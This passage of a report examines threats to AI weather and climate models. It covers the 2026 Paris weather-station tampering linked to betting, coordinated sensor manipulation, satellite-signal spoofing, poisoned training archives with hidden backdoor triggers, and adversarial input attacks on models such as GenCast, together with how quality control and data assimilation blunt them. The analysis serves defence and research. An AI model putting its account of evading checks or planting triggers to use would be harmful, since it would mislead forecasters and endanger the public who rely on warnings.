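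A PCA-based detector trained only on normal weather caught 3 of the 10 altered inputs at its most sensitive setting. After the researchers adjusted it using examples of Cyc-Attack, it caught 8 of 10 without flagging any clean inputs. Neither version caught any at the strictest setting. The adjusted detector was tested on the same attack it had learned from, and ten storms are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

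A simple range check might have caught some of these inputs. Deng and colleagues report that the altered values for the height of one pressure level, normally about 9 km above the ground, "slightly exceed" the natural range. Converted to metres, the highest altered value is about 770 metres above the maximum in their data on 285 cyclones. A range check would reject such values, but the detector can miss a few impossible values because it averages its errors over many variables and places.

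## Tampering with instruments, satellites and training data

Imgrund and colleagues assume that an attacker can alter the assimilated state directly. In practice, an attacker has to insert false values earlier, at the instrument, in transmission or storage, or in the archive used to train AI models.

Gamblers tampered with weather instruments and records long before computers. *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, an essay by the historian Jamie Pietruska in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites an 1871 newspaper report of speculators who blocked pipes to change a rainfall measurement. By the 1920s, betting syndicates in US cities were paying out on the official temperatures printed in newspapers. Gamblers offered weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly record. In St. Louis, some gamblers altered the figures while messenger boys were carrying them to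 newspaper offices, so the Weather Bureau asked newspapers to refuse any report with erasures.

### The Paris thermometer

The best-documented recent case concerns an automatic weather station that the French weather service, Météo-France, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport. In April 2026, the betting website Polymarket used the station's readings to settle bets on the highest temperature in Paris each day. The readings jumped by about 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and 5 °C on the evening of 15 April, and both jumps set the day's maximum, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On 15 April, the temperature had peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9 °C before the reading rose to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes.

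A check for impossible values would have accepted the 22 °C reading, since Météo-France's *Fiche climatologique* (2026) gives the site an average April high of 15.8 °C and an April record of 28.6 °C. The speed of the rise was much more unusual than the temperature itself. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found no other station in the area had recorded the spike.

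Humidity at the station fell sharply at about the same time. Heating air without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity, because warm air can hold more water vapour. Warming air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C cuts its relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60% to 44%. The fall therefore fits a heat source near the sensor better than a change to the temperature figure alone, though it doesn't prove that anyone held one there. Online forum users suggested a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but investigators have not publicly confirmed either.

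Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, noticed both spikes and reported them to Météo-France, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company, HD Rain, monitors the station for insurance contracts, independently did the same. Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the equipment, and the service then filed a complaint with the airport police.

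One Polymarket user won $14,000 on 6 April, and a user won about $21,000 on 15 April. Kennedy and colleagues describe the second bet as a bet on 22 °C, but Insurance Journal, which used data from the market, says the trader bet against 18 °C being the day's maximum. A bet against 18 °C wins on any other maximum, so anyone tampering with the sensor to win it would only have needed to push the reading high enough, without hitting an exact value.

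The trader staked $119 and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR. At that price, the market gave the bet a chance of about 0.6%:

implied chance = stake / (stake + profit) = 119 / 21,517 ≈ 0.0055

The trader staked 20 times their usual amount, then deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. This is suspicious, but it does not show that the trader went near the sensor or knew who did.

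The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to France's office for combating cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator ANJ. The regulator wrote that weather sensors "may have been hacked", and Météo-France's complaint alleges tampering with an automated data processing system. Neither description makes clear whether someone heated the sensor or broke into its software. Investigators have not publicly named a culprit or a method, and no court is known to have ruled on the tampering.

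However, on 16 July the regulator, ANJ, ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket on the legal grounds that the site advertised illegal gambling. ANJ also says the case revealed that Polymarket did not verify the identity of its users in France and the rest of Europe. Polymarket announced in August that it had gone to court over the block, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026), but that dispute will not determine what happened to the thermometer.

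The false readings could also have endangered flights, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for take-offs and landings. Hallali told Insurance Journal that a mistake in the data "can be dangerous", but there are no reports that the spikes affected a flight. On 19 April Polymarket began to settle its Paris bets with readings from Le Bourget airport instead. The bets still depended on a single station, and the incentive to tamper moved to Le Bourget's equipment.

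### Who profits from a false reading

The Paris contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and betting on the weather has grown quickly since. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that climate and weather trading at Kalshi, a US competitor of Polymarket, grew by 500% in a year and was on course for $1.1 billion a year. Someone who can heat a thermometer knows in advance what it will read, although the article's headline calls such markets "nearly impossible to insider trade" because nobody has secret knowledge of tomorrow's weather.

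Since 14 August, Kalshi has settled its bets on New York's daily maximum temperature with data from The Weather Company, a private forecaster, instead of the National Weather Service. This makes tampering harder if the company combines readings from many stations, because heating one would have little effect, but not if it passes on a single station's reading. The Weather Company may also earn a fee when readers open Kalshi accounts through its links, so it may gain from more betting on the data it supplies. Nobody has accused it of altering the figures, but its commercial interest is a reason for outsiders to be able to check them.

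Insurance can create a similar motive. Parametric insurance pays when a measurement crosses an agreed threshold, without requiring the customer to prove a loss. Suppose a policy pays €100,000 if an airport station reaches 35.0 °C. On a day with a true maximum of 34.8 °C, a reading 0.2 °C too high would earn the customer €100,000, and an error in the other direction on a slightly hotter day would save the insurer the same amount. An error this small is much harder to notice than the jumps in Paris. These contracts also fund monitoring of the instruments. Hallali said he spotted the manipulation quickly because his company certifies parametric policies for clients at the airport.

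A bettor can also change the event itself. Paddison (2026), in *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets*, reports that some sites take bets on wildfires and that experts fear the consequences. Checking the data can't prevent someone from lighting a fire to win such a bet, because the satellite image of the fire would be accurate.

No later case of tampering with a weather station for a bet appears to have become public, but there has been a suspected case of altered records in another field. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports that in late 2025 somebody changed a research institute's live map of the war in Ukraine long enough for Polymarket to settle a bet on the false basis that Russia had captured a city. Because the bet was settled from the published map, accurate original observations could not prevent the error.

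False readings can also have innocent causes, which makes tampering harder to recognize. John Dean, who runs the AI forecasting company WindBorne Systems, told Carrier Management that the company learned how noisy official station data can be by trading on weather markets. A sensor in direct sunlight, for instance, may read too high. WindBorne then changed how it prepares such data for training.

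### Why many small changes are harder to catch

In July 2026, Monique Kuglitsch, Jesper Dramsch, Franz Kuglitsch and Andrea Toreti warned in MIT Technology Review that the Paris case could be the mild beginning of a larger problem. Dramsch helps develop AIFS at ECMWF, a service that such tampering would affect. The four think human monitoring or existing statistical checks can usually catch tampering at a single station. They worry more about someone remotely changing the readings at many stations at once, by amounts that look plausible at each.

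The estimation formula from the start of this report helps to explain the concern. Suppose again that the short forecast has an error variance of 1 and each thermometer has an error variance of 2. If n thermometers measure the temperature of the same area and their errors are independent, the weight on their average is:

K = F / (F + O/n)

K rises from 0.33 with one thermometer to 0.91 with 20, so assimilation gives more weight to 20 agreeing instruments than to one. This is sensible when their errors are independent, but dangerous when one person has tampered with all the instruments. The table compares a large change at one of the 20 stations with a small change at all of them, using a simple average of the stations.

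| | One station raised by 5 °C | All 20 stations raised by 0.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from neighbouring stations caused by the change | 5 °C | None |
| Change in the stations' average | 0.25 °C | 0.5 °C |
| Change in the estimate, if the service accepts the data | 0.23 °C | 0.45 °C |

The single spike stands out from its neighbours and has less effect than the coordinated change. Comparing neighbours does not reveal the coordinated change, because they have all moved together. Comparing their average with the short forecast does not help much either. The two normally differ by about 1 °C in this example, mostly because of forecast errors, so an extra 0.5 °C would look ordinary on any one day. If someone continued the tampering for months, the average difference would reveal it, but forecasts would already have used the false data.

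One difficulty that Kuglitsch, Dramsch and colleagues stress is that careful checks of observations and station records take hours or days, while forecasts have to go out on schedule. They also point out that researchers at ECMWF are exploring AI forecasts made directly from raw observations, without the assimilation step that now filters those observations. Such a system would need to learn, or be given, another way to judge which observations to trust.

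The article describes possible attackers ranging from a lone bettor, to traders who bias forecasts of wind and solar power to move electricity prices, to a state or saboteur who triggers or suppresses a disaster warning. It is an opinion piece that reports no experiment, and it calls the risks relatively manageable for now. The only suspected real case among these involves a lone bettor. Traders and states have clear motives, but no one has shown publicly that either has altered weather observations in this way.

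### Interference with navigation and microwave signals

An attacker is unlikely to tamper with thermometers at 20 airports by hand, because that would take an accomplice at each one. Someone with access to the right computer or network could change the readings from all 20 from one place, either on their way to a forecasting centre or in the database where they are stored. Radio interference needs no such access, because it spoils a signal before the receiving instrument has turned it into data.

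Weather services use signals from GPS and other navigation satellites to measure the atmosphere. A weather balloon carries a receiver, and the service works out the wind from the balloon's drift. Other instruments measure how the atmosphere delays or bends the signals, which depends on its temperature and moisture. Jamming blocks the signals with radio noise, so measurements go missing. Spoofing replaces the real signals with counterfeit ones, so a receiver calculates a false position or time.

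A balloon that drifts 600 metres in a minute indicates a wind of 10 metres per second. If a fake signal makes it appear to drift 900 metres, the calculated wind is 15 metres per second. A false reading like this is more dangerous than a missing one, because the service knows when data are missing and can rely more on its short forecast and other instruments.

Military forces jam navigation signals mainly to stop drones and guided weapons. Any resulting loss of weather data is a side effect rather than an attack on forecasting, though the people affected may have no way to stop it. There is no well-documented case of jamming or spoofing causing a seriously wrong public forecast, and a forecasting service with many other observations would probably lose little from a local gap.

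Interference with microwave measurements is usually accidental. Satellites estimate the water vapour in the air partly from its natural emission near 23.8 gigahertz, and some 5G phone networks may use frequencies from 24.25 gigahertz upwards. Transmitters leak a little power outside their assigned band, and a satellite receiver can't tell this leakage from natural emission at the same frequency. The power of the natural emission is:

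P = k × T × B

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the apparent temperature of the scene in kelvins, and B is the width of the frequency band. For a scene at 200 kelvins and a band 270 megahertz wide, the power is about 0.75 trillionths of a watt. If leakage adds 1% to this power, the scene appears 2 kelvins warmer. Over the ocean, which looks cold at this frequency, such a small change could be mistaken for the effect of moist air.

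Hackaday's *How 5G Is Likely To Put Weather Forecasting At Risk* reports that people who run weather satellites regard the spread of 5G as a serious threat to their data. The physical mechanism is well established, but the size of the effect on forecasts is uncertain and depends on how many transmitters are in view, how much they leak and whether the weather service recognizes the contaminated readings. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a particular wrong forecast to a phone network. A hostile operator trying to steer a forecast as Imgrund and colleagues did would need fine control over the error at many places, but a transmitter on the ground affects only the satellite's view of the area around it, and only briefly.

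### Poisoned archives and hidden triggers

A false observation used only in today's forecast loses its influence as new observations arrive. If it also enters a training archive, an AI model may learn from it and repeat the error for as long as the model is in use. Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern in the input. This pattern is called the trigger, and the model behaves normally without it.

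A simple calculation shows why a backdoor needs so few false examples. An archive that covers 1979 to 2022 at six-hour intervals contains about 64,000 states of the atmosphere. Suppose a model learns from it to predict the temperature at one airport, and somebody has raised the correct answer by 5 °C in 100 of them. A model trained on squared error tends towards the average answer for each situation it can recognize, so its error in that situation is:

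error = q × 5 °C

where q is the share of examples of that situation that are false. If the 100 false examples are scattered at random, q is 100/64,000 and the error is 0.008 °C, which nobody would notice or profit from. If all 100 share an unusual pattern that occurs nowhere else in the archive, and the model learns to recognize it, then q is 1 for that pattern. The forecast will be 5 °C too high whenever the pattern appears and correct at other times.

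Average scores would not reveal the backdoor unless the test data contained the trigger. Similarly, the usual tests did not reveal the weakness of the model that Sun and colleagues trained on data without strong cyclones.

The calculation assumes that the model learns the false connection, but it may not. A weather model predicts many variables over the whole globe, so 100 examples may have too little influence on it. Developers also often continue training on newer data, which could weaken a backdoor. An artificial trigger would have to survive data assimilation, which might smooth it away before it reached the model. A natural trigger, such as a rare arrangement of high and low pressure, would avoid this problem, but the attacker would have to wait for it to occur.

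In experiments, researchers have planted backdoors in programs that classify satellite images, but no published experiment appears to have planted one in a global AI weather model or a climate emulator. The satellite results don't show that the same methods would work on GenCast or AIFS, because a model that must predict a consistent atmosphere is much harder to mislead than a classifier that labels a picture as forest or farmland. There is also no known real case of someone deliberately poisoning a weather or climate archive.

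The closest thing to a real example is AIFS Single, which learned a false local link between soil moisture and rain by accident. The case shows that a model with such an error can pass its developers' tests and go into operation at a major weather centre.

Corrupting the ERA5 archive would be especially damaging because so many models are trained on it, including GenCast, FourCastNet and AIFS. If the false values caused the same error in each model, a forecaster who compared them would see agreement and become more confident in the error. Many researchers also use ERA5 as the truth when they test a model, so they could score an error learned from corrupted data as correct.

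There are still independent checks on ERA5. Physics-based models do not learn their equations from it, and Deutscher Wetterdienst trained its AI model, AICON, on its own analyses. Readings from weather stations could also expose a false pattern in the archive. Corrupting ERA5 at its source would be difficult. Falsified old observations would have to get past the assimilation system that produces the reanalysis, and altering the finished grids would require access to their storage. An altered copy is more plausible, because developers often download the data from other organizations that host it. Such a copy would affect only its users, who could find the change by comparing it with the original.

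Openly published model weights create a similar risk. They give an attacker white-box access and also let an attacker alter the model and pass off the altered file as a genuine copy. The repair experiments by Pantiukhin and colleagues show that such edits can have large effects, though a backdoor that acts only in one situation would be harder to build. A small weather service can check that its downloaded file matches the developer's, but this does not help if the developer trained the original on corrupted data.

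## Whether such attacks would work on a real forecasting service

The attacks on GenCast, FourCastNet and GraphCast worked in experiments that gave the attacker a copy of the model and direct control over its input. No published study has done the same to a working weather service. Imgrund and colleagues nevertheless recommend that services delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust their data sources. The argument that AI makes a service easier to mislead has five premises:

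1. An attacker can alter enough of the observations that the service uses.
2. The changes survive quality control and data assimilation.
3. The attacker can work out which changes will produce the intended false forecast.
4. The attacker can keep the forecast false as the service renews it.
5. Physics-based models are less exposed to the same treatment.

An attack through the observations would work only if premises 1 to 4 were all true. If each independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 6%. Premise 5 is about how AI compares with older methods. If it is false, an attack might still work, but the move to AI would not have made the service easier to mislead.

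### Altering enough observations

ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million available to its physics-based system after quality control, according to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *From space to forecast*. Most come from around 90 satellite instruments, so each instrument supplies, on average, at most about 1% of the total. A single operator usually controls an instrument's data from the satellite to the point of distribution. A hostile operator would therefore not have to break into anything, which is the best argument for the premise.

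But an operator who supplies 1% of the observations cannot freely set 1% of the assimilated state. Satellites detect radiation, and the assimilation system infers temperature and humidity from it. The attack on GenCast changed every input variable, including wind, at every grid point. The operator of a temperature-sensitive instrument could change the wind only indirectly, through the relationships between variables that the assimilation system applies.

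There is also no known case of anyone altering a satellite's data to change a forecast. The suspected tampering in Paris involved one thermometer.

An intruder in the service's network could edit the assimilated state directly, without tampering with the observations, and this is the situation the experiments imitate. But that intruder might also be able to edit the finished forecast, whichever kind of model produced it.

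### Getting past quality control and assimilation

The one-variable formula from the start of this report shows what happens to a false reading. Suppose the short forecast gives 18 °C, a sensor reads 22 °C, and the two are equally uncertain. The weight K is then one half:

estimate = 18 + ½ × (22 − 18) = 20 °C

Before this step, the service checks whether the reading is believable. *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF compares each observation with what the short forecast predicts for the same time and place. The simplest rejection rule discards any reading that differs from the forecast by more than a set multiple of the usual difference. If the forecast and the sensor have independent errors, each typically 1 °C, the usual difference is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 °C. The table shows the effect of a limit at three times this value, about 4.2 °C.

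| Sensor reading | Difference from forecast | Decision | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5 °C | 0.5 °C | Accept | 18.25 °C |
| 22 °C | 4 °C | Accept | 20 °C |
| 23 °C | 5 °C | Reject | 18 °C |

The limit stops any one reading from moving the estimate by more than about 2.1 °C, and an attacker who exaggerates beyond it achieves nothing because the reading is rejected. A stricter limit of 2.5 times the usual difference would also reject the reading of 22 °C, but it would reject more genuine readings, especially in unusual weather, when the short forecast is most likely to be wrong.

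Such limits can't stop changes of hundredths of a degree, but an attacker would have difficulty producing the required pattern of changes. Assimilation spreads the influence of each observation over the surrounding area. Suppose an attack requires one grid point to be 0.01 °C warmer and the next one 0.01 °C colder. A false reading halfway between them would push both in the same direction, whatever its value. Most of the FABLE attack's changes were in fine detail like this, which assimilation is likely to smooth away. The attacker also has too few observations to set every value. An average instrument supplies well under a million usable observations a day, while GenCast's two starting states contain more than ten million numbers.

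Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker controls only the observations, not the grid. They argue that their limit on the added noise is conservative, which addresses doubts about the size of the changes but not about their pattern.

The attacker does not need that exact pattern, however. They could search for the most damaging change among those that observations can produce. In the one-variable case, the calculation is short:

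effect of the reading on the forecast = K × effect of the starting state on the forecast

If a starting temperature 1 °C higher raises tomorrow's forecast by 3 °C, and K is one half, then a reading 1 °C higher raises the forecast by 1.5 °C. Weather centres have made the full version of this calculation for more than two decades to find which observations are most useful (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025, *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*). Assimilation therefore weakens and blurs an attack but does not rule it out. How much of the effect would remain is unknown, because none of the attack studies described here passed altered observations through an operational assimilation system.

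Weather centres also monitor observations over time. ECMWF calculates statistics for each type of data, instrument and area, uses automatic programs to look for anomalies, and compares its results with those of other centres. This comparison could expose changes made only to the data sent to one centre. It would not expose changes the operator made at the source, because every centre would receive the same false values. Tiny changes that average out to zero would barely affect the statistics.

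### Forecasting directly from observations

Future forecasts may not always depend on assimilation. ECMWF is developing Direct Observation Prediction (AI-DOP), in which an AI model learns from observations and forecasts directly from them, without an assimilated state. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) describes a prototype that runs in real time. The centre runs two versions every day, with grids of about 100 and 30 km. The model processes the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour steps before forecasting. It uses data from only some of the available instruments, and ECMWF lists real-time quality control among the remaining challenges.

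The forecasts are already good near the ground. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues) compares an earlier model of this type, GraphDOP, with ECMWF's physics-based model at the same resolution for June 2022. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP's temperature forecasts began with a typical error of 1.8 °C, versus 2.4 °C for the physics-based model, and remained more accurate until the fourth day. Higher in the atmosphere, the two models were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the physics-based model was more accurate. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter.

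Other groups are working on the same problem:

- *FuXiWeather2* (2026) presents a global system that turns raw observations into a ten-day forecast within minutes.
- *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) describes ObsCast, which makes hourly regional forecasts. One AI model converts the observations into a grid, and a second forecasts from it.
- *HealDA* (2026) reviews earlier systems and finds clear weaknesses. Aardvark Weather matched ECMWF's physics-based forecast only at the longest lead times, when its own maps were visibly smoothed. FuXi Weather's estimate of the present weather was about as inaccurate as a 42-hour forecast, or worse.

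Google already operates WeatherNext 3, which combines raw satellite images with an assimilated state. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) report in *WeatherNext 3* that the images are at least five hours more recent than the assimilated state. At 14:00 UTC, for example, the model receives images up to 13:00, while its other input is a two-hour forecast from the 06:00 state. The images are therefore its only new evidence about the weather in the last five hours before the forecast. This makes WeatherNext 3 the most relevant operational model for testing attacks on raw data, but no such test appears to have been published.

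Imgrund and colleagues warn that models of this type would let an attacker directly calculate how each observation affects the forecast. Laloyaux and colleagues have since done this calculation for GraphDOP, for scientific reasons. They found that the satellite readings with the most effect on the 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, a remote island in the Southern Ocean, lay to the west, where the island's weather comes from. The calculation needed only one graphics processor and used a reduced version of the model. It altered no forecast, but it confirms that an attacker with a copy of such a model could calculate these effects without imitating an assimilation system.

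A forecasting service that gives up assimilation could still keep the checks it provides. GraphDOP predicts observations, so its operators could compare each new reading with the model's prediction. FuXi Weather needed a short forecast as an input to stay stable when observations were sparse. At ECMWF, the prototype and the physics-based system draw on the same store of observations, so the centre can still check those observations against a physics-based forecast. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) presents the new method as a second stream of forecasts beside the existing one.

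The risk is greater for a service that has only the direct model. Burrows (2025), in slides from ECMWF, says the approach uses no physics-based fields, even in quality control. The ObsCast paper recommends its method to organizations that want better local forecasts without the burden of running a physics-based system. These organizations would also have the fewest independent forecasts of their own to check a suspicious observation against. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) predicts that services will adopt direct forecasting cautiously and combine it with existing methods at first.

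### Computing the changes

For many AI models, an attacker can obtain everything the calculation requires. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a comparison of forecasts of dangerous weather, used AIFS Single parameters downloaded from a public website and starting states from an open archive of ECMWF data. Deng and colleagues cite such public availability as their reason for assuming white-box access in their attack on cyclone forecasts.

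The task is much harder if the model is secret. The attacker then has to try a change, see how the forecast responds, and try again. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 attempts would be at the low end for an attack of this kind. With one forecast every 12 hours, this takes:

1,000 × 12 hours = 12,000 hours = 500 days

With hourly forecasts, the time would fall to about 42 days. But each attempt would involve tampering with real observations, so the attacker would risk discovery 1,000 times. The weather would also change between attempts, so tampering that worked once might not work again.

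An attacker could avoid this by collecting a service's published forecasts and training an imitation of its model. Imgrund and colleagues think this would also be slow, because the attacker cannot choose the weather that the imitation learns from. The attacker could also compute the changes on an open model and hope that they work on the secret one. This sometimes works with image classifiers, but the weather studies described here did not test it between two global forecast models.

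Researchers may run even a published model differently from the forecasting service that uses it. *Extreme Weather Bench* started AIFS from a public 0.25-degree grid, whereas ECMWF starts it from a finer version of the same data. The difference hardly matters for most research, but it might matter for an attack that depends on thousandths of a degree.

Timing is probably a greater difficulty. In the GenCast experiments, the program had the exact starting state before it computed the changes. A real attacker would have to alter the observations before the service calculated that state. Rasp and colleagues explain that a global assimilated state includes observations made up to three hours after its nominal time, and that the service needs about three more hours to produce and publish it. By the time the attacker can download the state, it is too late to change the observations used to produce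 it.

The attacker would therefore have to work from a short forecast of the atmosphere's state. The errors in this forecast would typically be 400 times as large as the attacker's changes if the GenCast study's 0.25% limit is read literally, and about 14 times as large if it is read more loosely. The attack might still work, because the most sensitive places may be nearly the same in the predicted and actual states, and because it already has to work despite GenCast's random noise. But Imgrund and colleagues report no test in which the attacker had to guess the state.

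### Keeping the forecast false

Services update their forecasts continually. If an attacker fakes a storm forecast for two days ahead and the service updates every six hours, it will issue eight more forecasts before the storm is due. A service that updates hourly will issue 48. Suppose the attacker has a 90% chance of controlling each update, independently of the others. The chance of controlling all of them is 43% for eight updates and less than 1% for 48.

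How long the attack has to last depends on its purpose. A trader might profit from a single false wind forecast that moves electricity prices for an hour. An attacker who wanted to hide a hurricane would have to keep it out of the forecasts until it was too late to evacuate.

Imgrund and colleagues note that repetition could also help the attacker, because each short forecast carries earlier observations forward. Suppose the sensor in the earlier example keeps falsely reporting 22 °C while the true temperature stays at 18 °C, and each estimate becomes the next short forecast. The table compares an isolated sensor with one that has nine untampered neighbours, all as uncertain as the short forecast.

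| | Estimate from the isolated sensor | Estimate with nine honest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| After one assimilation | 20.0 °C | 18.36 °C |
| After two | 21.0 °C | 18.40 °C |
| After three | 21.5 °C | 18.40 °C |
| In the long run | 22.0 °C | 18.40 °C |

At the isolated sensor, the estimate approaches the false value. The difference that quality control checks also shrinks, from 4 °C to 2 °C and then 1 °C, so the sensor looks more reliable the longer the tampering continues. If nearby sensors report correct values, the error stops growing almost immediately. No actual case would match these figures exactly, because air moves and the forecast's uncertainty changes. But a sustained attack is more likely to succeed over a poorly observed ocean than over Europe.

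The attacker also has to convince the forecasters. Arif and colleagues note that a meteorologist could discover corrupted data if the altered forecasts diverged from the observed weather. A false forecast for Thursday also implies certain weather on Tuesday evening and Wednesday, which forecasters can check before Thursday.

A false storm may also look wrong on the map. Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, attacked a version of GraphCast with a 0.25-degree grid. They could control the tracks of tropical cyclones, but the storms had unrealistic gradients of temperature, wind and pressure-level height. In a real cyclone, these quantities change sharply over a short distance near the centre. The attacks blurred these changes, even in a version of the model that its developers had trained to produce sharper forecasts.

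This result, from a conference abstract without detailed figures, suggests a real difficulty for an attacker but not a dependable safeguard. GraphCast blurs cyclones even without an attack, so a forecaster might not be suspicious of a slightly blurrier one. GenCast produces sharper maps, and Imgrund and colleagues judged the false development of Cyclone Amphan plausible. Froelich and Engelke are also looking for ways to make their synthetic storms more realistic for research, and an attacker could use the same improvements.

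### Whether physics-based models are safer

Physics-based models are also sensitive to small errors in the starting state, because the atmosphere they simulate is chaotic. Meteorologists have long studied which errors affect forecasts most. ECMWF's assimilation system relies on an adjoint model, a program that traces a change in the forecast back to changes in the starting state, much as the gradient does for a neural network.

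ECMWF also looks for singular vectors, the patterns of initial error that grow most over a chosen period:

growth = size of the error at the end / size of the error at the start

The centre adds disturbances based on these patterns to the starting states of its physics-based ensemble, as *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) describes. It does this so that the ensemble covers the ways the forecast is most likely to go wrong. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) presents a method that finds fast-growing errors without an adjoint model, by running a forecast model repeatedly from slightly different states. Its developers tested it on the AI model Pangu-Weather, but it also applies to physics-based models.

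When the initial errors are tiny and random, physics-based models are more sensitive than AI models. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several models with initial disturbances of different sizes. The smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in ICON and a simpler physics-based model, but much more slowly in the AI models. They attribute the slower growth to the training data, which leave out the small, fast motions that make errors grow quickly in the real atmosphere. They also compared the published versions of Pangu-Weather that forecast in 24-hour and 1-hour steps. The 1-hour version amplified small errors much more like a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version.

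*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and also concluded that the AI models do not reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors well. Its evidence is weaker, because all the forecasts began on the same day in June 2021. At a scale of about 400 km, GenCast, AIFS and FourCastNet 3 already had about as much spread at the first step as the physics-based ensemble, so there was little rapid growth left to observe. Only NeuralGCM started with much less spread, and it did not catch up.

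These studies do not show how the models would respond to an attack, because an attacker does not choose errors at random. Suppose a model has 100 independent patterns of error, one of which grows tenfold in two days while the others stay the same size. A typical random error contains a little of every pattern and grows only by a factor of about 1.4, while an error made entirely of the dangerous pattern grows by a factor of ten. A model can therefore look stable in every test with random noise and still have a serious weakness.

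The best reason to think that AI models are more exposed than physics-based models is that attackers can compute their gradients more easily. Standard software calculates the gradient of a neural network automatically, and anyone with a good graphics processor can run a published model. For a physics-based model, the gradient comes from an adjoint, a large program that specialists have to write and maintain. A neural network may also have learned sensitivities that do not exist in nature, whereas the equations of motion limit how a physics-based model can respond.

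ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, and its physics-based model use the same input, so false values that data assimilation failed to remove would affect both forecasts. Nobody has reported a direct comparison of how much error the same altered initial state causes in each kind of model's forecast.

### Scientific uses of the same calculations

Researchers use these methods to learn how real storms and heat waves develop. Laloyaux and colleagues examined a storm that began as Hurricane Martin and reached Ireland in November 2022. In GraphDOP's one-day forecast, the satellite readings that most affected the predicted air pressure came from just west of Ireland, around the storm itself. In its two- and three-day forecasts, they came from progressively further west. GraphDOP had learned to use readings from upstream, where the weather systems were coming from, which is a reason to trust its forecasts.

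Scientists can also search for the worst weather that could plausibly occur. Froelich and Engelke explain how Whittaker and Di Luca (2025), in *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, adjusted a model's starting state to make a heat wave even more extreme. Planners can use such scenarios to ask whether hospitals and power grids would cope with an event worse than any on record. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* applies a related idea to rainfall.

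The calculation resembles an attack, but its purpose and standard of success are different. An attacker needs people to believe a false forecast, even if the model reaches it through a relationship that does not exist in nature. A scientist has to reject that result, because a heat wave produced by a quirk of the model is not evidence about the atmosphere. Research on realistic scenarios can therefore help separate the atmosphere's true sensitivity from weaknesses in the model. Keeping models secret from attackers would hinder this research, because the scientists would lose access too.

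### Which premises hold

Experiments have shown that an attacker who knows the exact starting state of a published AI model can compute damaging changes to it. A government or satellite operator could plausibly alter enough observations, but there is no known case. Nobody has demonstrated that the changes would survive data assimilation or that an attacker could sustain them through repeated updates. The claim that physics-based models are less exposed is only partly supported. Attacks on them are harder to compute, but these models can also amplify small errors, and their response to the same attack is unknown.

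AI has made it easier to find a harmful change, but there has been little testing of how hard it is to get that change into an operational forecast. A weather centre could test this safely by altering archived satellite readings, passing them through its full assimilation system, and starting an AI model and a physics-based model from the result. Repeating the test with a model that forecasts directly from observations would show how much protection assimilation provides.

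## Errors and manipulation in emissions estimates

Analysts infer most emissions figures because no instrument can directly measure something like a city's total carbon emissions, and they now use AI for part of this work. In methane detection, a model looks for the gas itself in satellite data. Climate TRACE, a coalition co-founded by former US Vice President Al Gore, uses AI in its worldwide inventory to estimate some of the activities that cause emissions, such as road traffic, and then uses ordinary arithmetic to convert the activity into tonnes of gas.

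### From satellite images to tonnes of gas

Methane absorbs infrared light at particular wavelengths. NASA's EMIT instrument, on the International Space Station, records 285 wavelengths for every 60-metre patch of ground. A program called a matched filter maps the patches where methane appears to have absorbed some of the light. Some rocks, roads and buildings have a similar effect, so the map also contains many false detections. A neural network, trained on plumes that analysts have outlined by hand, then picks out groups of patches shaped like gas drifting away from a source.

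To turn a plume into an emission rate, analysts also need the wind:

emission rate = wind speed × mass of methane in the plume / length of the plume

If a plume 2 km long holds 500 kg of methane and the wind blows at 2 metres per second, the source releases 0.5 kg per second, or 1.8 tonnes an hour. If the wind was really 3 metres per second, the rate is 2.7 tonnes an hour. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (Růžička, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses winds from the ERA5 reanalysis, so an error in ERA5's winds would also change the methane estimate.

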